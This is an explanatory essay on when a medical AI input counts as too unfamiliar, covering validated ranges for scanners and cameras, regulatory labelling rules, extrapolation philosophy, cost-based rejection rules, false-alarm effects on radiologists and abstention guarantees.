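A hospital seldom knows how its model reaches an answer, but it can find out which kinds of scan people have tested the model on. So another definition is that an input is too different when it falls outside the validated range, meaning the equipment, patients and conditions under which someone has tested the system and found it acceptable. Under this definition, a scan from an untested machine needs a flag even if the model would read it correctly, because nobody has evidence either way.

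A hospital needs only a record of tests to apply this definition, not the training distribution or the right answer for the scan. Several industries already keep such records.

### Authorised cameras

Medical regulators sometimes authorise a diagnostic program only for named equipment. The US regulator, FDA (2023), cleared a new version of EyeArt, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). The clearance covers three cameras, two from Canon and one from Topcon, and specifies two photographs of each eye, with a 45-degree field of view and at least 1.69 megapixels.

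The previous version was authorised for the two Canon cameras alone. To add the Topcon, the manufacturer ran a clinical study at six sites that had supplied no training data, and analysed accuracy on 336 eyes of 171 people. EyeArt found more than mild retinopathy in 70 of 73 affected eyes photographed with the Canon cameras and in 68 of 72 photographed with the Topcon. The new camera made little or no difference, so a rule based on model failure would have given no general reason to flag its photographs. Under the validated-range definition, they were too different until the study and acceptable afterwards. (The manufacturer had also updated the software's check of image quality, so the study doesn't show how the old version would have done.)

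FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, from 2018, names only the Topcon camera for a competing program, IDx-DR. Before the 2023 clearance, IDx-DR was therefore authorised to read Topcon photographs but not Canon ones, and EyeArt the reverse. In July 2026, FDA (2026) cleared a third program, iPredict-DR, which uses another camera, the iCare DRSplus, according to Fierce Biotech. Nobody could tell from the photographs alone which program is authorised to read them.

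### Roads, runways and molecules

An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that developers support an autonomous system with a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough. The argument covers only the operational design domain, so nobody can assume the system is safe outside it.

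Software can also fail on inputs inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues describe software that recognises traffic signs in a car built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain. The software may not have learned a rare European sign because few training images show it, and it may have failed to learn another European sign because of the training settings the developers chose. A check against the declared domain would pass both European signs. The validated range can be narrower than the domain because it includes only the conditions that testers covered.

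Testers also have to decide how to treat new combinations of familiar features. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) uses the example of a model that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Suppose engineers have tested the model on one runway by day and by night, and on a second runway only by day. Valentin asks whether a new combination, here the second runway at night, should count as out-of-distribution even if the model performs well. It should if the validated range is a list of tested combinations, but not if the range is separate lists of runways and lighting conditions. Valentin proposes withholding random combinations from training and testing the model on them, which would give some evidence about whether separate lists are good enough.

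Chemists call their version the applicability domain. They use models to predict a chemical's properties, such as whether it is poisonous to fish, from its structure. Under principles the OECD agreed in 2004, a model needs a defined applicability domain before regulators consider relying on it. A simple domain might include molecules with a weight between 100 and 500 and a score between −1 and 5 for how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water. If all the heavy molecules in the training data have high scores, a heavy molecule with a low score is within both limits but unlike any in the training data. Chemists often set these limits from the training data without separately testing the model near the edges, so an applicability domain can be just another measure of distance from the training data.

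### What the rules require

US rules on medical software rely mostly on tests and labels. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, covers programs that help doctors judge whether a lesion may be cancer. Manufacturers must test enough cases to estimate performance separately for each important patient group and each important way of acquiring the images. The label must describe the compatible imaging hardware and protocols and warn of situations in which the program may fail, such as poor image quality.

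eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* requires makers of retinal software to describe how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, set minimum specifications, and measure how much the results vary with the camera and its operator. They must also warn users not to screen for other diseases with it. According to eCFR, a 2025 rule on measuring liver iron requires instructions for checking images before the software processes them. None of these rules requires software to score how unfamiliar an image is.

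European law takes a similar approach. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, if a device works with other equipment, its instructions must identify that equipment or state any known restrictions on combining them. The AI Act of 2024 will require makers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy they found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A manufacturer could comply with these provisions by writing a good manual, but the hospital would have to make sure someone follows it.

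### Checking the header

Software can do much of that work. CT scanners normally save images in the DICOM format, which stores a header of text fields with the pixels. These fields include the scanner's manufacturer, model and software version, the slice thickness and the reconstruction filter. The hospital can keep a list of the tested values and flag any scan whose header is missing or doesn't match the list.

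A lookup suits the scanner case well. It catches every scan from an unlisted manufacturer as long as the header is correct, and it needn't stop any familiar scans, whereas a detector might needlessly stop one in twenty. It works whether or not the new machine's grain is visible, and whether or not the model has learned to ignore that grain.

The hospital has to choose the right fields, however. In the British mammography study, the model's recall rate tripled after a software upgrade, although the manufacturer stayed the same. A list of manufacturers would have missed the change unless it also included software versions. Staff can also remove headers for privacy or lose them by exporting a scan as an ordinary picture. Flagging every scan without a header is safe, but it may annoy people who send many such files.

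### Faults that no header records

A lookup can catch new values only in the fields it checks, so it misses changes that no field records. For example, ink on the skin can mislead a classifier, but a camera doesn't record whether there is ink in the picture. Hodge and colleagues list other faults of this kind, including a camera that starts to blur, a sensor mounting that works loose, and a program that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit, so that a mild 20-degree day is treated as a hard frost. In all these cases, the equipment could be exactly what the engineers tested.

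The retinal programs deal with some faults by checking the image itself. EyeArt can return "ungradable" instead of a diagnosis, and about 1% of the people in its study still had no result after staff had widened their pupils where necessary. *IDx-DR*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary of the program of that name, recommends that such patients see an eye specialist, because they may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract. Users must also not submit poor-quality images or pictures of anything other than the retina, so the program's safety depends partly on them for those inputs.

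Testers can't list a condition they haven't thought of. If they had described the tested range before 2020 as "adults with suspected pneumonia", it would have included the first patients with COVID-19, even though nobody had tested the system on that disease. They could have listed each cause of pneumonia they had covered, but a hospital often doesn't know the cause when it takes the scan.

Even a study's own records leave the limits of the tested range unclear. EyeArt is authorised for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The study excluded people who had ever had a blocked blood vessel in the retina, although some of them would fall within that authorisation. Of the 171 people in the accuracy analysis, 147 were white, 18 were Black and one was Asian. The pigment at the back of the eye varies between people and affects the colour of a photograph, so one Asian participant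 may not be enough to treat Asian patients as within the tested range.

By a rough calculation, a model must get at least 59 independent scans from a group of scans right, with no mistakes, to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A model with a true error rate of 5% would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. Covering 4 machines, each with 3 reconstruction settings and 5 groups of patients, means testing 60 combinations, which takes at least 3,540 scans with known diagnoses. Few hospitals will test that many, so most will test some combinations and assume that the results carry over to the rest.

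### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed when that assumption is justified in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mostly with examples from biology and social science. Scientists test a substance on rats because they cannot ethically test it on people, and then draw conclusions about people. In the simplest form of this reasoning, which Steel calls simple induction, they assume that a result carries over unless they know of a reason it should not. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. A hospital that had never looked into the differences between scanners would have no reason to doubt its model on any of them.

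To get better grounds, scientists have to show that rats and people are alike in the respects that matter. But to show this, they seem to need to know how the substance affects people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates it with a causal chain. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y in one population. Anyone who confirms both links in a second population has learned that X causes Y there, and no longer needs the evidence from the first. A hospital faces the same problem when it wants to apply test results from one scanner to another. It needs to know that the two machines affect the model in the same way, and the obvious way to find out is to test the model on the second machine.

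Steel replies that scientists can work out the process in one population and then compare only the stages where an important difference is likely. He calls this comparative process tracing. Ideally, they choose a late stage that every effect must pass through, because any important difference earlier in the chain will show up there.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to its effect on people. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. In the second, mice removed the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Researchers also found that aflatoxin caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells grown in a laboratory. They concluded, without testing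 aflatoxin on people, that rats were the better guide.

Khosrowi accepts that this can work but thinks the example is unusually favourable. People had already eaten food containing aflatoxin, and some had developed liver cancer. The question was whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was also common among them. Policymakers usually have to predict the effect of something that nobody in the new population has tried. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in another may use them for fishing. There can be no statistics on how people there use the nets until someone hands them out. Khosrowi suggests other evidence, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking people what they would do with a net.

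A hospital can apply Steel's method to a new scanner. The lungs affect the scanner's measurements, which affect the image, then the network's features, and finally its answer. The scanner can affect the answer only through the features, so they are a natural stage to compare. Engineers could scan a phantom, an object made of known materials, on the old and new scanners and check whether the network computes similar features. This corresponds roughly to the experiments on human cells. But a phantom differs from a lung, and some reconstruction algorithms adapt to the measurements, so the two scanners might lead to similar features for the phantom but different ones for patients.

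Comparing features from ordinary patients avoids that difficulty and needs no diagnoses. But if the two machines scan different people, the hospital can compare only the overall distributions of features, which can match even when the model's answers are wrong. This happened when a faulty setting swapped black and white. A difference in features may also be harmless, as Chai and colleagues found with one network on slides from different scanners.

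So Steel's method is probably more useful for deciding what to test first than for replacing tests. The hospital is also better placed than the toxicologists, because once it has the new machine, it can run the model in the background while radiologists read every scan as usual, then compare the model's answers with theirs. This makes extrapolation unnecessary, which is a problem for a philosopher trying to justify extrapolation but not for the hospital. Because of the circle, though, each new machine may need its own tests.

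The EyeArt clearance shows how a regulator handles this. The manufacturer supplied new clinical data for the Topcon camera, but the published results give a single set of figures for the two Canon models, and data from six sites are used to represent every clinic that might buy the program. Clinics plausibly differ less than cameras do in ways that affect EyeArt, but that is a judgement about relevant similarity. The hospital or regulator again has to decide which cases to group together, which is the reference class problem.

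### Language models

General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, seem well suited to a definition based on tests. Their developers disclose little about the training text, so outsiders cannot compare a question with the training distribution. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content, but a summary is too coarse to show whether the model has seen anything like a particular patient's letter. But anyone with access to the model can test it. Testers should use unpublished material where they can, because a model may do unusually well on questions that were in its training data.

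Defining the range is much harder. Hodge and colleagues note that the operational design domain of a fully autonomous vehicle, meant to drive anywhere, covers the whole real world. Similarly, no question falls outside the intended use of a chatbot that people may ask about anything. A check against intended use would therefore never flag a question, while a check against a strict list of tested questions would flag nearly all of them.

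The hospital can make progress by choosing one job for the language model, such as summarising the letters that doctors write when patients go home. It might define the range by department, language and length of letter, along with the model version and the instructions it receives. With 10 departments, 4 languages and 3 lengths, there are 120 combinations, and 59 flawless summaries for each comes to 7,080. Someone has to check every summary against the original letter. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an allergy, and two doctors may disagree about whether an omission matters, so "found acceptable" is harder to establish than for a model that answers yes or no.

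Conversations make the range even harder to cover. After the first exchange, the model's input includes its own earlier answers. If it can give one of 10 substantially different replies at each turn, even a patient who always types the same five messages could produce 10,000 different conversation histories before the fifth reply. Testers can only sample these histories.

A developer may also update the model while the hospital's software stays the same. US rules require makers of retinal software to state in advance how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model may know only that the version number has changed. A cautious hospital would treat the new version as untested and repeat at least some of its tests.

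For a narrow job, then, a validated range can work much as it does for scanners. Software can check the department, the length of the letter and the model's version, and can usually recognise the language. As with ink on skin, it can't easily detect that a letter describes a treatment no tester had considered. If the hospital lets staff type any question they like, it has no useful list to check, and good results on medical exams would not be enough to show that the model can handle those questions. Relying on exam results leads back to Steel's circle, because the hospital would have to know that exam questions resemble its staff's questions in the respects that affect the model.

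### The six inputs by validated range

For the pneumonia model, whether to flag an input depends on what the hospital has tested. Suppose it has tested the model only on correctly prepared chest scans from the original manufacturer's machines and on copies of those scans rotated by up to 10 degrees.

| Input | Verdict | How software could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 5 degrees | tolerate, because the tests cover it | no check needed for small angles |
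| Upside down | flag | a separate check of the image, since the header may be wrong |
| Another manufacturer's machine | flag until someone tests it | header |
| Disease absent from training | flag, unless the tests included it | often impossible before a diagnosis |
| Photograph of a cat | flag | header missing or wrong |
| Ordinary scan that the model misreads | tolerate | nothing to find |

The scan rotated by 5 degrees and the scan from the new machine now get different verdicts only because the hospital has tested the model on rotated scans but not on scans from that machine. If it runs that test and the results are good, the verdict on the second scan changes, even though the scans and the model stay the same.

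The unfamiliar disease shows why it helps to separate testing from training. Developers may have trained the model without any scans of collapsed lungs but tested it on 200, and found that it correctly answered "no pneumonia" and that doctors still looked for other causes. Collapsed lungs would then be inside the validated range. If the tests didn't include any, those scans are outside the range, but the header can't show that before a doctor has made the diagnosis.

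The misread scan passes because it comes from a tested machine and a tested kind of patient. If the model misread 3% of such scans in testing and was still judged acceptable, the hospital should expect about 30 errors in every 1,000, and the lookup will flag none of them. But it will flag every scan from the new machine, including those the model reads correctly.

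## Weighing missed errors against needless alarms

Checking headers won't find the ordinary scans that the model misreads, and radiologists can't reread every scan. So the hospital has to weigh radiologists' time against the harm from uncaught mistakes. By this definition, an input is too different when the harm from letting the model answer would, on average, outweigh the time a person would spend looking at it.

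### Chow's rule

Suppose a radiologist's review always finds the right answer and counts as a loss of 1, while a missed error counts as a loss of 50. If the model has a chance p of being wrong about a scan, the expected loss is 50p if the hospital lets it answer and 1 if the hospital flags the scan. The hospital should therefore flag a scan when 50p > 1, meaning the chance of error is above 2%, and let the model answer the rest.

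This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Researchers call the general approach selective prediction, or classification with rejection. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for any number of possible answers. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the system should flag an input when the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. Here c is 1/50, so the model may answer only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. They point out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, because the decision is the same at 98.5% as at 99.9%.

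*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that for any review cost, some density ratio with a threshold produces the same flags as Chow's rule. But that ratio falls as the model's expected loss rises, so nobody can calculate it from the images alone.

The rule is easy to adjust for imperfect reviews. If radiologists miss 20% of the model's errors, the expected loss from flagging a scan is 1 + 10p. Flagging then has the lower expected loss when p is above 2.5%.

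One kind of error may also be worse than the other. If a missed pneumonia is 50 times as bad as a review, and a false "pneumonia" is 5 times as bad as a review, the hospital should flag a "no" when the chance of pneumonia is above 2%, and a "yes" when the chance of no pneumonia is above 20%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that people usually don't know how bad each error is, but even a rough range helps. If a missed error is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a review, the threshold lies between 1% and 5%, and the hospital can already decide whether to flag any scan whose chance of error is outside that range.

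### One scan, two decisions

Suppose the model has a 3% chance of misreading a certain scan. If a hospital sends patients home on the model's "no" without a doctor looking at the scan, the expected loss is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, so the hospital should flag the scan. Another hospital uses the same model only to decide which scans its radiologists read first. They read every scan by evening, so an error causes a delay of a few hours, a loss of, say, 5 units. The expected loss is then 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, and this hospital should accept the scan without a flag.

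The scan, the model and the training data are the same in both hospitals, so a definition based only on those three things must lead to the same verdict in both.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a review causes. At night, the only radiologist on duty might have to leave an emergency to review a flag. If that raises the harm of a review to 3, the threshold rises to 6%, and the first hospital should leave the scan until morning. This is uncomfortable because the patient who waits is in no less danger at night, but the hospital must also consider the emergency patient.

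### What 1,085 flags are worth

A hospital rarely knows the probability p that the model will misread a given scan, so it relies on a detector that also makes mistakes. Suppose the model misreads 1% of 10,000 scans, and the detector flags 95% of those 100 misread scans and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. The detector raises 95 + 990 = 1,085 flags, and about one in eleven is on a misread scan.

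| Policy | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Detector | 1,085 | 5 | 1,335 |
| Review every scan | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The detector greatly reduces the hospital's losses even though most of its flags are needless. A flagged scan has an 8.8% chance of being misread, and a review is worth its cost above 2%. If a missed error cost only 10, however, the hospital would lose 1,000 without the detector and 1,135 with it. The losses are equal when a missed error costs about 11.4.

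The result also depends on how common errors are. If the model misread only 0.1% of scans, the same detector would raise about 1,009 flags, and fewer than 1% of them would mark actual errors. Even with a weight of 50 on each missed error, the hospital would do better without the detector.

The same is true of alerts for disease. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40–50% of alerts for bleeding in the skull would be false among unselected emergency patients. The share of false alerts is lower among patients at greater risk, such as those with head injuries.

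### How people respond to false alarms

The calculation assumes that radiologists review every flag properly. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool that flags possible bleeding in the skull. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. That is a problem because a warning is most useful when the reader has missed something.

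Some staff stop responding to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Nurses ignored alarms, and in some cases staff switched them off on purpose.

The size of this effect is hard to predict. In the road-hazard experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, once there were false alarms, participants ignored the warnings in both the more and the less reliable condition. Some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers complied less when false alarms were more common, while others had found little difference. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that overriding an alert is not necessarily a sign of fatigue or bad care, since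 there may be a good reason for it.

The most useful evidence comes from German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied software that alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram to be normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The software showed alerts for 2,233 of 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses.

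So about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, almost the same share as in the calculation, and radiologists still accepted nearly half of the alerts. But they saw alerts for fewer than 1% of women, while the hypothetical detector flags almost 11% of scans. The software also marked the suspicious area, so radiologists could check it. An OOD flag that only marks a scan as unfamiliar would probably be harder to act on.

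Even a careful review can reach the wrong conclusion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with a model, using past mammograms from two British centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules. Arbitrations rose by 53%. The pairs corrected many false alarms, but they also overruled the model in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. In 80 of these, the cancer had been found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

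The readers had some reason to overrule the model. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases with a known cancer location, the model had marked the wrong place. The readers also had earlier images in most of the 93 cases, and often said that these had changed their decision. Still, it is too optimistic to assume that review always finds the right answer.

False alarms can also mislead people who do pay attention. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the software, but only 7 of 30 when it marked a false finding. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

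A hospital should therefore consider how its staff are likely to respond to flags when it chooses a threshold. Suppose radiologists ignore half of the 1,085 flags at random. Reviews then add about 543 to the total and missed errors add 2,625, making about 3,168. A stricter threshold might catch only 70 of the 100 errors but raise 297 needless flags instead of 990. If radiologists review all 367 flags, the total is 1,867. The more sensitive setting is better if they review every flag, with a total of 1,335, but it may be worse in a busy department where they ignore many of them.

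### Holding a whole site

Flagging scans one at a time doesn't work well when a new scanner makes every scan slightly riskier. Suppose that on the old machine, the model has a 1% chance of error on nine scans in ten and a 41% chance on the tenth, for an average of 5%. Under Chow's rule, the hospital flags only the tenth.

A new machine then raises the chance for ordinary scans from 1% to 4.3%, which brings the average to 8%. The ordinary scans are now above the 2% threshold too, though none stands out from the rest. To follow the rule, the hospital would have to flag every scan from the machine. It would be simpler to stop relying on the model for that machine until someone has checked it.

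A small check can't reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. Among 50 scans with known diagnoses, the hospital would expect 2.5 errors at the old rate and 4 at the new one. The standard deviation at the old rate is √(50 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.5 errors, so four errors could easily occur even if the rate hadn't changed. Among 500 scans, the hospital would expect 25 errors at the old rate and 40 at the new one. The standard deviation at the old rate is then about 4.9 errors, so the difference is about three standard deviations. If the hospital treats 34 or more errors as a warning, it has about an 86% chance of noticing the higher rate and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

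The check requires 500 reviews. An extra 3 errors per 100 scans adds a loss of 1.5 units per scan, or 15,000 units over 10,000 scans. If the hospital could fix any problem it found, the check would be worth doing even with only about a 4% chance of such a problem.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 past screenings from five British services. The model performed about equally well on machines from three manufacturers. But it recalled 10.9% of women screened on one manufacturer's newer machine, compared with 6.3% on the same manufacturer's older one.

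The researchers then ran the model in the background at 12 sites in London, where it did not affect anyone's care. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, above the intended rates. After about two weeks, the researchers reset its threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC for finding cancer was 0.98, the same as on the older data. The model therefore still ranked the images well and only its threshold was wrong, which reviewing mammograms one at a time would not have revealed.

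Recall rates give an early warning because the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. Doctors found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London study, so a change in how many the model missed would take much longer to detect. But recall rates varied considerably from week to week, which can hide a gradual change.

Some Swedish breast radiologists surveyed in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* said they would trust a model only after thorough testing on their own site's equipment.

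*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that PQ learning lets a classifier decline single inputs, aiming for few errors on the new distribution, Q, and few rejections on the training distribution, P. Testable distribution shift, another approach, lets the learner reject the whole new distribution. PQ learning suits a rotated image, because software can straighten it, or the hospital can accept it, without concluding anything about the next patient. If the hospital installs a new scanner, testable distribution shift is the more suitable approach.

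### When nobody knows the chance of error

Chow's rule needs an estimate of p, and these estimates are usually least accurate for unfamiliar inputs. If a model estimates a 0.5% chance of error on an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a cat, the rule lets it answer even if that estimate is wrong.

Experiments support this objection. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on artificial data, increasingly damaged photographs, and cancer images from a different hospital system. As covariate shift grew, the classifiers fell further below the accuracy that a perfect choice of which inputs to answer would have given. They kept answering hard inputs with too much confidence.

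The hospital can use an upper limit on p instead of the model's own estimate. Testing 59 scans without a mistake rules out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and ruling out one above 2% with the same confidence takes 149. An untested machine has no such limit, so a cautious hospital holds its scans. Weighing missed errors against needless alarms therefore gives a reason to stay within the validated range. But the limit applies to the machine's scans on average and doesn't guarantee that any particular scan is safe.

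Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, offer a guarantee that doesn't use the model's confidence. Their method takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new ones, and considers every rule in a chosen class that fits the training labels. It then chooses which new inputs to flag so as to minimise the highest total penalty possible under any of those rules.

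Suppose a model classifies scans by a threshold on mean brightness. Healthy training scans go up to 0.48 and diseased ones start at 0.52, so any threshold between the two fits the training data, and the model uses 0.50. A new scan at 0.70 may be brighter than anything in training, but every threshold that fits classifies it as diseased, so the model can answer. A single scan at 0.51 needs a flag, because some thresholds that fit classify it as diseased and others as healthy.

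The method doesn't flag every input on which some rule disagrees with the model, because that could mean flagging everything, even when nothing has shifted. Suppose each rule that fits the training data disagrees with the model on at most one of 100 new scans, but for every scan there is some rule that disagrees. All 100 would then be flagged for review. If one error is as bad as 50 reviews, letting the model answer every scan is at most half as bad as reviewing them all, since the model makes no more than one error whichever rule is correct.

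If an error costs 1 and a review costs α, the expected loss per scan is at most

α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The method uses n labelled training scans and n unlabelled new ones, and d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. If α is 0.02, TV is 0.1, d is 10 and n is 10,000, the bound is about 0.032. That is 1.6 in the hospital's units, compared with 1 for reviewing every scan. With 100,000 scans of each kind, the bound falls to about 0.28 in the same units, which is low enough to be useful. For a neural network, whose VC dimension is far larger, the bound would usually be too weak to help.

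The guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs, but it also requires that the true rule belongs to the chosen class and stays the same. A new scanner can change that rule. If it makes every scan 5% brighter, some healthy patients' scans can move above 0.52, where every rule that fits the old scans gives "disease". The method then lets the model misdiagnose those patients.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider errors that nobody can undo. At each step, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The aim is to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

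The paper first shows that asking for help isn't always enough. Suppose the possible inputs fall into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. If the agent asks far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may add only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it.

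The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that occasionally asks the mentor at random and learns the mentor's behaviour from the answers. It also asks when it is about to take an action and the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took that action. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

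This proof supports flagging unfamiliar inputs, but it relies on an assumption called local generalization. The assumption is that using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × ‖x − x′‖, where L is a fixed number and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs in some feature space. If L is 0.5, using the mentor's action for an input 0.02 away adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

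The assumption is demanding because it requires that confusing two nearly identical inputs do almost no harm, even when they call for different actions. A scan with a tiny early cancer can have almost the same pixels as a healthy one, yet missing the cancer may be fatal. The assumption might hold in a feature space that separates the two scans widely.

Plaut and colleagues note that the algorithm requires only the distance to the nearest earlier input, not the features or L, and suggest that an OOD detector could supply that distance. But the guarantee applies only if the distance reflects which inputs can safely share an action, so the hospital still needs a good measure of closeness.

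The agent may also need to ask many questions. Leaving out constants and other factors, the upper bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features. Over a million steps, that gives 100,000 questions with one feature, about 720,000 with ten, and about 966,000 with a hundred. An agent may need far fewer, but a hospital can't conclude from the proof that its model will soon work alone.

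The mentor also has to be almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

### What to do with the six inputs

Operators should decide how to respond to an alert before the system goes into use. Hodge and colleagues describe a plan that covers the immediate action, the likely impact and the steps to fix the problem. For the pneumonia model, the hospital could accept the scan, correct it, flag the case for a radiologist, hold the site, or refuse the file.

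The order of the checks matters because the model's confidence means little for a file it should not have been given. Software should first check the header and confirm that the file contains a chest scan. It can then correct the orientation, and only after that compare the estimated chance of error with the threshold.

| Input | Action | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 5 degrees | accept | tests on rotated scans found no harm | correct it if the tests find errors or the answer depends on the angle |
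| Upside down | correct | software can turn it back | flag the case if the orientation is uncertain or left and right may be swapped |
| Another manufacturer's machine | hold the site | any errors may affect every patient scanned on it | accept its scans after a good local check, or after a repair and a second check |
| Disease absent from training | flag the case | "no" could send a sick person home | accept if tests cover the disease and doctors still look for other causes after a "no" |
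| Photograph of a cat | refuse | no answer about pneumonia makes sense | flag the case if the software is unsure what the file shows |
| Ordinary scan that the model misreads | accept, unless its estimated chance of error is above 2% | nobody knows beforehand that the model will misread it | a different cost of review or error, or a better estimate |

Rejecting the cat photograph saves a radiologist's time, but the hospital should still contact whoever sent it. A patient's real scan may be missing, and if the system silently deleted the photograph, that patient would be left without a diagnosis. If several upside-down scans arrive in a day, someone should turn them the right way up and also check the export software for a fault.

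An unfamiliar disease is the hardest case to act on, because the detector may not flag the scan. The hospital can reduce the harm from a missed flag by having a radiologist look at the scan of every patient with unexplained symptoms, even when the result is "no".

The hospital also has to check how many errors on ordinary scans get past the threshold. The model in the earlier example misread 3% of ordinary scans and was still judged acceptable. If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a review, skipping the review has an expected loss of 1.5 per scan, compared with 1 for doing it. Radiologists should therefore read every ordinary scan unless the detector can identify a group with an error rate below 2%.
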